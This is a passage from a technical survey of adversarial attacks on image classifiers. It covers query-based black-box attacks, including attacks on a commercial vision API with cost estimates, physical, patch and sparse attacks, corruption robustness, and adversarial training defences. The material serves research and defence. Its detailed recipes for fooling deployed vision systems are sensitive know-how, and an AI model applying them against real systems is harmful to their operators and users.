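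Computing a universal perturbation δ requires a set of images and a network with known gradients, but applying it only requires adding it to an image. This suits an attacker who has no time to compute a new perturbation for each image, such as one altering live video. A universal perturbation can also transfer to other networks. Because the same pattern must work across many images, it has to be larger than a perturbation computed for a single image.

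As a compromise between the two, the attacker can train a second network, called a generator, to take in an image and output a suitable change in one pass. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best generator fooled Inception-v3 on 98.8% of images but the vision transformer on only 53.5%.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns its scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. The simplest method queries the model with one colour value raised slightly and again with it lowered, then divides the difference in score by the difference in colour value. This takes two queries per colour value, or 536,406 for a single gradient of Inception-v3. ZOO, an attack from 2017, estimates slopes pixel by pixel in this way and uses them in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

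Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead. (Ilyas also led the relabelling experiment published a year later.) Their estimate, which they call NES after natural evolution strategies, follows from a short calculation. Let F(x) be the target class's probability, and let u be a list of random numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging F over noisy copies of the image gives a smoothed score

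S(x) = E[F(x + σu)]

where σ sets the amount of noise. To find the slope of S, write the average as an integral over all noisy images θ = x + σu, each weighted by its density:

S(x) = ∫ F(θ)·π(θ) dθ, with π(θ) proportional to exp(−‖θ − x‖₂² / 2σ²)

Only the density depends on x. Its gradient with respect to x is π(θ)·(θ − x)/σ², and since θ − x = σu, this equals π(θ)·u/σ. Therefore

∇S(x) = (1/σ)·E[u·F(x + σu)]

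The right-hand side contains only scores, which the attacker can get by asking. Using each u together with its opposite, −u, cancels much of the random error. With n such pairs, the estimate is

g = (1/2nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ·[F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)]

The two-value classifier from the earlier examples shows how this works. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 155, which an attacker at the point (120, 80) can query but not see written out. With σ = 1 and u = (1, 0.5), the two scores are 6.5 and 3.5. Half their difference is 1.5, which multiplied by u gives (1.5, 0.75), with the wrong sign for x₂. A second pair with u = (0.5, −1) has scores of 7 and 3 and gives (1, −2). The average is (1.25, −0.625), which points in exactly the same direction as the true gradient, (2, −1). (The match is exact only because these two samples are perpendicular and equally long.)

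With 268,203 values, the estimate is far rougher. If the score is nearly linear around the image, the cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of values. With 50 pairs, the cosine is about 0.014, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, though still about seven times better aligned with it than a random direction. The attack works because the errors largely cancel over many steps, while the small components along the true gradient add up.

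Ilyas and colleagues used the estimate in projected gradient descent, following the sign of g. They gave each of 1,000 images a random target class and allowed changes of up to 0.05, or 12.75 grey levels. The attack produced the chosen label on Inception-v3 for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to compute a single gradient value by value. The 12.75-level limit probably helped a great deal by leaving plenty of room for error. With exact gradients, Carlini and Wagner needed only 1.5 grey levels on average for random targets.

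### When the target reveals less

Many commercial systems show scores for only a few classes, and some show no scores at all. A random target class is then usually missing from the answer, so there is nothing to measure. Ilyas and colleagues get around this by starting at the other end:

1. Take a photograph of the target class, which the network already labels as the attacker wants.
2. Move it towards the original image by clipping every value to within a certain distance of the original, as far as possible without losing the target label.
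3. Use the gradient estimate to raise the target's score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, reducing the distance each time, until it is within the budget.

If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker needs a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to the current image many times and count how often the network still gives the target label. Noise changes the label more often when the image is near the boundary of the target class, so the count rises and falls much as the score would. This method needs many queries because each gradient estimate uses many counts, each of which takes many queries.

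| What the attacker sees | Chosen label reached on Inception-v3 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

All three rows use the same budget of 12.75 grey levels, and the last row uses 100 images instead of 1,000. Hiding the scores doesn't prevent the attack, but it raises the number of queries needed more than 200-fold. One image-checking service charged about $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with all probabilities and about $6,500 with labels only.

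Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system. It returned at most ten labels per image, with scores that didn't add up to 1, and had no published list of its several thousand classes. They still made it output labels they chose, and they describe this as the first targeted attack on that system.

### Random search and boundary attacks

Square Attack uses the model's scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a random square in the image and shifts each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit of the budget. The attack keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the others, and otherwise discards it. The squares start large and get smaller during the search. Since nearly every value stays at the edge of the budget throughout, the attack doesn't use queries to test small changes, which are less likely to work.

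AutoAttack includes three gradient-based attacks and Square Attack. A defence that makes gradients useless can defeat the first three without making the network more robust, but Square Attack uses random search, which doesn't depend on gradients.

A boundary attack needs only the network's predicted label. It starts with an image that the network already labels as the attacker wants, which may look nothing like the original. The attack moves this image towards the original until the label is about to change, then follows the boundary between the two classes. Each round takes a small random step sideways and a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Newer versions use the labels of many noisy copies of the image to estimate the boundary's orientation, so they waste fewer steps.

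A boundary attack starts from an image the classifier already mislabels and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The number of queries determines how close it gets. An attacker who stops early still has a misclassified image, but its difference from the original is visible.

Query-based attacks work only if the target answers enough queries, and these queries are easy to recognise because thousands of them are nearly identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes a defence that checks a user's past queries for this pattern, and finds that it stops existing attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence can spread the queries further apart, transform each image before sending it, or compute part of the attack on a surrogate. The paper also tests such attacks, allowing a modified NES attack up to 5 million queries per image.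 The defence also requires a way to link queries from the same attacker, and it offers no protection against an image made entirely on a surrogate, because the attacker sends that image to the target only once.

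## Photographs, rotations, patches and other changes that are not small pixel noise

In the attacks described so far, the attacker gives the network an exact image file. Many systems take their images from a camera, so the attacker controls only what is in front of it. Rotating an image, bending it slightly or covering one corner with a sticker can also change the label, so an attacker may not need small pixel noise.

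### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work when seen through a camera. They attacked Inception-v3 digitally, printed the original and altered images on an office printer, and photographed the pages roughly head-on with a phone in normal indoor light. A program then cropped and straightened the photographs. They did not adjust the attacks for any of these steps.

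Among images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the destruction rate is the share that it labels correctly again once they have been photographed. The table shows the share that stayed wrong. Each entry comes from a test of 102 randomly chosen images.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.9% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
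| Iterated, away from the right class | 28.3% | 47.6% | 47.9% | 59.6% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 17.9% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 27.8% |

The attacks rank in the same order as for transfer between networks, with FGSM first and the least-likely attack last. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. The individual figures are imprecise because only about 35 to 80 of the 102 images in each test met the conditions for inclusion in the destruction rate.

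Some of the surviving errors are unrelated to the attack, since the network also mislabels some photographs of unaltered images. A second experiment used only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and mislabelled with at least 80% confidence after it. For the least-likely attack at 2 grey levels, the network mislabelled 6.9% of the photographs of altered images and 7.8% of the photographs of unaltered ones, so the attack no longer had a measurable effect. For FGSM at 16 grey levels, the figures were 94.9% and 18.2%.

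Kurakin and colleagues also simulated parts of the process on 1,000 images with perturbations of up to 16 grey levels. Changing the brightness or contrast restored the right label for fewer than 5% of the examples made with FGSM or the ordinary iterated attack. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did so for up to 80% or 90% of the iterated examples.

### Optimising over many views

A change much smaller than photographing the image can undo an attack. OpenAI enlarged its adversarial cat, which Inception-v3 had labelled "desktop computer", by a factor of 1.002, and "tabby cat" became the most probable label again. In an image 299 pixels wide, this zoom moves the left and right edges by about 0.3 pixels and everything else by less. Athalye's "guacamole" cat also stopped working when he rotated it by 22.5 degrees. These results suggested that adversarial examples posed little danger to systems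 that see an object from changing viewpoints.

The attacker can respond by including the changes of view in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this expectation over transformation. They choose a distribution T of transformations t, such as random rotations, and look for the image x′ that maximises

E[log P(ŷ | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

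Both averages are over transformations drawn from T. The first is the average log-probability of the target label ŷ. The second, weighted by λ, is the average visible difference between the altered and original images after the same transformation. The distance d is Euclidean distance in LAB, a colour space where colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can draw a few random transformations at each step, compute the gradient through each one and follow the mean. In Athalye's guide, each step uses 10 random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way. After 300 steps, with changes limited to 8 grey levels, the average loss was 0.0023, or a probability of about 99.8% for "guacamole". The earlier version, which failed when rotated, had a limit of 2 grey levels and used one gradient per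 step. In general, a wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the image.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images and random target labels. The transformations combined rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling, shifts, noise and changes in brightness. On average, the network gave an altered image the target label under 96.4% of the transformations and the right label under 0.9%. It labelled the original images correctly under 70.0% of the transformations.

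For a three-dimensional object, the attacker changes the texture, meaning the colours of the surface. In any given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the picture is t(x) = Mx + b, where x is the texture. The renderer computes a new M and b for each pose, and the gradient with respect to the texture is then easy to calculate. Across 10 digital objects with 20 target labels each, the network output the target label in 83.4% of random poses.

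The team then added camera noise, lighting changes and printing errors to the distribution and 3D-printed two of the objects in colour. They photographed each one 100 times, from many sides.

| Printed object and target label | Target label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it did not give the attack's target label for an altered print, it often gave a similar one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. Two objects are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, but they show that the network can misclassify one fixed object from most angles. Some of the textures in the study are visibly altered, although people can still recognise the objects.

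The method offers no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution, and it fails if the distribution is too broad. For example, no image could remain adversarial under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. The 2026 transfer attack by Liang and colleagues uses the same kind of averaging.

### Rotation and translation

A rotation or shift can change the label of an ordinary photograph without any added noise. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

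u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv

The attack has only three parameters, the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv, so an attacker can try a grid of values. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations. They counted an image as correct only if the network labeled it correctly for every combination. They tested a ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy is close to Inception-v3's.

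| Search on ResNet-50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No transformation | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 47.8% |
| Grid, shifts only | 60.4% |
| Grid, rotations only | 45.0% |
| Grid, both together | 31.4% |

Gradient steps were no better than a single random guess at finding rotations and shifts that fool the network, although they are very effective at finding pixel noise that does. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck on one of them. The angles that fool the network on a given image can also lie in several separate ranges.

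The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. Ten random tries reduce accuracy to 47.8%, whereas the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries, though it also had to make the classifier output a chosen label.

Rotating an image cuts off its corners and leaves black areas, but this is not the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that no content was lost, and trained a network on them. The grid search still reduced its accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%. A lack of rotated images in training doesn't fully explain the errors either, because adding random rotations and shifts to ordinary training raised accuracy under the grid search only from 31.4% to 32.9%. In tests on smaller images, training against ℓ∞ noise gave little protection against rotations and shifts.

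Turning the object itself has an even larger effect. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 digital objects, mostly vehicles, against a plain background. Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the usual views correctly. When the team chose positions and orientations at random, the median accuracy per object was 3.1%. A turn of about 8 to 10 degrees around one axis could make a correct label wrong. The network also mislabelled real photographs of vehicles in unusual poses, such as an overturned school bus.

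The 3.1% accuracy probably overstates the weakness, because many random poses put the object far from the camera, where it looks small. Correct labels were concentrated among poses close to the camera. ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, but a network that fails on about 97% of all poses would produce a similar figure by chance.

### Smooth warping

A warp gives every pixel its own small displacement. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, look up each pixel i of the new image at a slightly shifted position (uᵢ, vᵢ) in the original. This position usually falls between pixels, so they take a weighted average of the four nearest ones:

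x′ᵢ = Σ x_q·(1 − |uᵢ − u_q|)·(1 − |vᵢ − v_q|), summed over the four neighbours q

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 200. If the first pixel's value is instead sampled 0.3 pixels towards the second, linear interpolation gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130. The value has changed by 30 grey levels, nearly twice the largest common ℓ∞ limit, although the edge still looks the same.

To find the displacements, Xiao and colleagues minimise Carlini and Wagner's margin loss for the target label plus τ times a smoothness penalty:

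L_flow = Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²), summed over neighbouring pixels p and q

Here Δu and Δv are a pixel's horizontal and vertical displacements. The penalty depends only on how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ, so it is zero when the whole image moves by the same amount and large when neighbouring pixels move by very different amounts.

The warping attack produced the chosen label for 99.6% and 98.8% of images on two CIFAR-10 networks. For Inception-v3, Xiao and colleagues give examples but no success rate. In one example, the network labels a photograph of a mountain bike "goldfish" after one warp and "tabby cat" after another. The warps are hard to see. In a test, 93 people saw an ImageNet-type photograph next to its warped copy for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the warped copy 47.0% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not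 tell the two apart.

Blurring the warped CIFAR-10 images by averaging 3 by 3 blocks of pixels restored the right label for about half of them. When Xiao and colleagues attacked the network with the blur included, the attack again succeeded almost every time.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) applies the same idea to colour, warping only the image's colour components and leaving its brightness unchanged. This makes the change harder to see, because people perceive fine detail mainly through brightness.

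### Patches

A patch attack may change the pixels in one small area as much as it likes but must leave the rest alone. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made patches that work on any picture. They look for the patch p that maximises

E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or rescaling. This is expectation over transformation with the background image and the location also chosen at random.

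Patches trained on five networks, including Inception-v3, to produce the label "toaster" worked far better than a pasted picture of a real toaster. The attack also worked in print. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when a printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), these patches need to cover about 10% of the image to succeed roughly 90% of the time, or about 35% of the image if the attacker disguises them as something else.

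Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with a much smaller patch of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, placed where it would not cover the main object. When they optimised the patch for one image and one position, the network output the target label in 91% of cases. However, these patches could use colour values outside the valid range, and moving the patch by one pixel restored the original label.

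They then trained patches with valid colours on 100 images, using random positions. These patches produced the target label 74.1% of the time when placed in the corner of 100 new images. Success depended heavily on the target, as a "baseball" patch worked over 90% of the time on most kinds of images, while a "volcano" patch mostly stayed below 25%, perhaps because people and networks recognise a volcano by its overall shape.

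Brown and colleagues think patches work because each picture in ImageNet training has a single label, so the network learns to find the most conspicuous object and ignore the rest. Karmon and colleagues doubt this. When they followed the gradient from patched images back to the original label, the necessary changes were often as much outside the patch as inside it. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because a gradient shows where a small change would have the most effect, which may not be the area that determined the label.

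### A few pixels

An attacker can also limit the number of changed pixels instead of confining the changes to one area. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs from the original. This count is usually called the ℓ0 norm. Most sparse attacks do not limit how much each chosen pixel may change.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed one pixel per image. They chose its position and colour using differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidates into new ones and keeps those that work better. The method needs only the network's probabilities. It succeeded on 16.04% of ImageNet test images, with an average confidence of 22.9% in the wrong label. The network was AlexNet, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, so the success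 rate is weak evidence about Inception-v3.

Fooling Inception-v3 takes more than one changed pixel on most images, but still very few. *SparseFool* (2018) introduced an attack that approximates the boundary between classes by a flat surface and changes the pixels that move the image towards it fastest. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), this attack fooled Inception-v3 on every image, changing a median of 0.14% of the pixels, or about 125 of 89,401. It took about five seconds per image.

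*GreedyFool* (2020) reports a median of 80.5 changed pixels for the same attack on Inception-v3 and 27 for its own attack. The gap between 125 and 80.5 suggests that results depend on the choice of images and settings, so small differences between sparse attacks mean little. Changes to so few pixels can still be visible as isolated dots of the wrong colour, especially against a smooth background.

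### Blur, noise and weather without an attacker

Networks also fail on damaged images that nobody designed to fool them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a standard test for this, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity.

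In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary Inception-v3 with a clean accuracy of 75.9%. The table shows its accuracy on some of the corruptions, averaged over the five levels.

| Corruption | Accuracy of Inception-v3 |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 68.6% |
| Fog | 60.0% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% |
| Contrast | 45.2% |
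| Pixelation | 42.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 40.3% |
| Blur as through frosted glass | 26.4% |

Accuracy differed widely between severity levels, which the averages don't show. Under reduced contrast, it fell from 68.2% at the mildest level to 9.7% at the most severe. The published ImageNet-C files are harder to classify than corruptions computed on the spot, because saving them as JPEG files adds a little more damage. For frosted-glass blur, accuracy was 26.4% when the corruption was computed on the spot and 19.3% on the published files.

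Hendrycks and Dietterich compare networks by dividing each network's total error on each corruption by AlexNet's and averaging the results. With AlexNet at 100, VGG-19 scores 88.9 and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Most of this improvement comes from higher accuracy on clean images. When they counted only the extra errors caused by corruption, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. In 2025 tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger models and more training data both helped against visible damage.

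ImageNet-C measures average-case robustness, while adversarial attacks measure worst-case robustness:

average case = E[P(f(c(x)) = y)], averaged over corruptions c

worst case = P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε)

Suppose a network mislabels one in every thousand noisy copies of each image. Its average-case accuracy is 99.9%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero if an attacker can choose among all those copies, because the attacker can always pick one that the network mislabels.

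Ford and colleagues connect the two for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Take a linear classifier and an image at ℓ2 distance D from the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The label changes when it exceeds D, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Solving for the distance gives

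D = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance D from the image to its nearest error is about 0.23. For an image the size of Inception-v3's input, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × 518, or about 52, so the nearest error is over 200 times closer than a typical noisy copy. This ratio grows with the number of pixels, because more pixels make the noise longer but don't change D.

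Deep networks aren't linear, but when Ford and colleagues compared the networks' error rates in noise with the distance to the nearest errors that PGD could find, the results for most images were close to the formula for linear models. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect from networks that make mistakes in noise. The result applies to Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance. They found a more complicated relationship for other corruptions, such as fog and contrast.

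The formula also shows why random testing can't rule out adversarial examples. If a network labels 1,000 noisy copies of an image correctly, its error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With σ = 0.1, under the formula, the nearest error could then be only 0.27 away, a change far too small to see. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much stronger noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

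## Training on attacked images

Adversarial training uses attacked images, generating new ones at each step because the changes that fool a network shift as its weights change. Training on random noise didn't protect Inception-v3. After Kurakin and colleagues trained it on two kinds of noise, its accuracy under FGSM at 16 grey levels was about 32%, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training for the same number of steps. Training on noise had also hardly helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier.

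### The 2016 experiment on Inception-v3

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception-v3 in batches of 32 images. They attacked 16 of them with one step towards the least likely class, using the network's current weights, and left the other 16 unaltered. All 32 kept their correct labels. The loss for a batch was

[Σ L(clean images) + 0.3 · Σ L(attacked images)] / (16 + 0.3 · 16)

Attacked images made up half of each batch but had only about 23% of the weight in the training loss. Fifty machines each processed a separate batch at every step, so a full run of about 150,000 steps used 240 million images, or about 187 passes through the training set.

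Kurakin and colleagues chose the budget for each attacked image at random, between 0 and 16 grey levels, because a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only attacks at that budget. They also found it important to mix clean and attacked images in each batch. Inception-v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by their mean and spread over the current batch, so it would scale clean and attacked images differently if they were in separate batches.

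| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 16, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 29.5% |
| Iterated, away from the right class | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% | 25.9% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

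Training raised accuracy at 16 grey levels from 29.5% to 73.9% against the attack used in training, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points. It barely improved accuracy against the iterated version of the attack. In the first row, accuracy is higher at 8 grey levels than at 2, so the attack must have become worse at finding harmful changes.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples. This took a lot of computation, lowered accuracy on clean images and gave no robustness. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

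### Label leaking

Surprisingly, a network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It correctly labelled 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 grey levels, compared with 76.6% of clean images.

FGSM uses an image's correct label to compute how to change the image. Because it takes only one step, the change is a simple, predictable pattern, and the network can learn to infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label but wrongly when it didn't.

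The effect disappeared when the attack used the least likely class, which it can find without the correct label. It also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied. An older MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images also leaked labels, but only 79 in 10,000. That was too few to push its accuracy on attacked images above its accuracy on clean ones, which explains why nobody had noticed the problem before.

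### Wider and deeper networks

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether a network's size affects its robustness by multiplying the number of filters in every convolution of Inception-v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. With ordinary training, networks of medium width were the most robust. With adversarial training, wider networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks, and at twice the normal width the ratio was close to 1. Wider networks were also generally more robust to iterated attacks, with some exceptions, but their ratios stayed well below 1.

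Adding two Inception blocks also helped slightly. Adversarial training reduced the deeper network's clean accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 0.8, and the network labelled 74.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack at 16 grey levels.

On smaller images, Mądry and colleagues found a larger effect of network size. Small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against a strong multi-step attack. This is probably because a robust network has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around the images, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating only the images.

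### Why the one-step defence looked better than it was

Training against a one-step attack can make a network robust, or it can defeat that attack only by making the loss so curved near each image that a single gradient poorly predicts the most damaging change. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the adversarially trained Inception-v3 had this kind of curved loss and was not robust.

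The loss after a one-step attack was 19% of the loss after an iterated attack for an ordinary Inception-v3, and 7% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to an attacker, which is a form of gradient masking.

Two simple attacks confirmed it at 16 grey levels:

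- Tramèr and colleagues changed each value at random by 8 grey levels, then followed the gradient for the other 8. Accuracy fell from 73.4% under the plain one-step attack to 35.2%. Two gradient steps left it at 41.7%, so the first step was more harmful when it was random than when it followed the gradient.
- Images made on an ordinary Inception-v4 reduced accuracy to 63.7%. An attacker without the weights therefore did more damage than one who had them and took a single step.

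### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch takes its attacked images either from the network being trained or from one of several fixed networks trained beforehand. The network being trained can distort its own gradients, but this doesn't weaken attacks made with the fixed networks.

The method produced two versions of Inception-v3 that researchers still use as targets for transfer attacks. The first used an ordinary Inception-v3 and a ResNet-50 as fixed sources, and the second added an Inception-ResNet-v2. Both trained for about 280 passes through the data. The table's last column gives accuracy under the most successful attack transferred from three networks not used in training.

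| Inception-v3 version | Clean accuracy | One step, white-box, ε = 16 | Worst transferred attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| One-step adversarial training | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

Most of the benefit came from using any outside networks, not from adding more of them. A third fixed network hardly improved resistance to transferred attacks, and it left fewer batches for attacks generated from the network being trained, which explains the drop in the middle column.

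An Inception-ResNet-v2 trained the same way came first among 70 entries in an early round of the 2017 NIPS defence contest. It labelled 95.3% of attacked images correctly, on a test set the organisers deliberately made easy. Many later entries built on it.

The method does not protect a model from an attacker who has its weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that iterated attacks and the random-start attack worked about as well as before. Their theoretical guarantee for black-box attacks applies only if a future attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training.

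Within a year, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow reported such an attack in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They made adversarial images on a surrogate model that they had trained against multi-step attacks. These images reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception-v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. When the attacker had full access to the Inception-v3 model's weights, its accuracy was 1.3%.

The choice of surrogate explains much of the difference. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same effect on CIFAR-10, where their robust network kept 86.0% accuracy on PGD images made on an ordinarily trained copy but only 64.2% on images made on another robust copy. Tramèr and colleagues' contest result and their own transfer tests therefore overestimated the protection, because every surrogate used was trained either ordinarily or on attacks of only one or two steps.

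### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal of adversarial training as a min–max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed changes and L for the loss. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that minimize the average of these worst losses. If the worst loss for an image is small enough, no allowed change can alter the label the network gives it.

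The training loop approximates the two parts in turn:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. From a random allowed starting point for each image, run several steps of PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images.
4. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, then return to step 1 with new images.

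There is no need for several random starts per image, because each image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

The two-value classifier from the earlier examples shows what this changes. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 155, and for the image (120, 80) the score is 5 and the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007. An ordinary training step would hardly adjust the weights. With a budget of 2 grey levels, the worst allowed image is (118, 82), where the score is −1 and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is about 109 times steeper there, so the weights now change noticeably. In general, the worst-case score is

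s − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|)

so training can improve it by raising the score or by shrinking the weights. The penalty grows with the number of inputs that have weight, which discourages a classifier from adding up many faint signals.

Step 3 treats the attack's change δ as fixed, even though the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. At a maximum, moving δ slightly doesn't alter the loss to first order, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. Real networks aren't smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied on observing that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

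"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 images attacked with seven steps of PGD. Each step changed a pixel by up to 2 grey levels, and the total change was limited to 8. The network's accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

### Why several steps matter, and what they cost

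A one-step attack computes a single gradient at a known point, so training can defeat it just by distorting the loss around that point. PGD starts at a random point and recomputes the gradient at each step, which lets it avoid such local distortions. Training against PGD therefore has to reduce the loss across much of the set of allowed perturbations.

Adding a random start to single-step training isn't always enough to make a network robust to multi-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their attack, which combines one random step with one gradient step. The network reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. One step can be enough when the allowed perturbation is small, because the loss is nearly linear over short distances, so FGSM finds almost the same change as PGD.

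Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with N attack steps therefore takes N + 1 pairs of passes per update, compared with one in ordinary training. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) gives 5 to 20 as the usual range for N, so training takes about 6 to 21 times as much computation.

### Inception-v3 with multi-step training

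Kannan and colleagues trained Inception-v3 against PGD attacks, the first such attempt on the full ImageNet task. Training took about six days on 50 GPUs and used both clean and attacked images, as in the 2016 recipe. Against white-box attacks that changed each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, the network's accuracy was only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks.

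Adversarial logit pairing adds a second term to the loss, which penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked version. It raised accuracy under white-box attack to 27.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images to 72%. However, the attacks in these experiments took at most ten steps and aimed at a chosen label.

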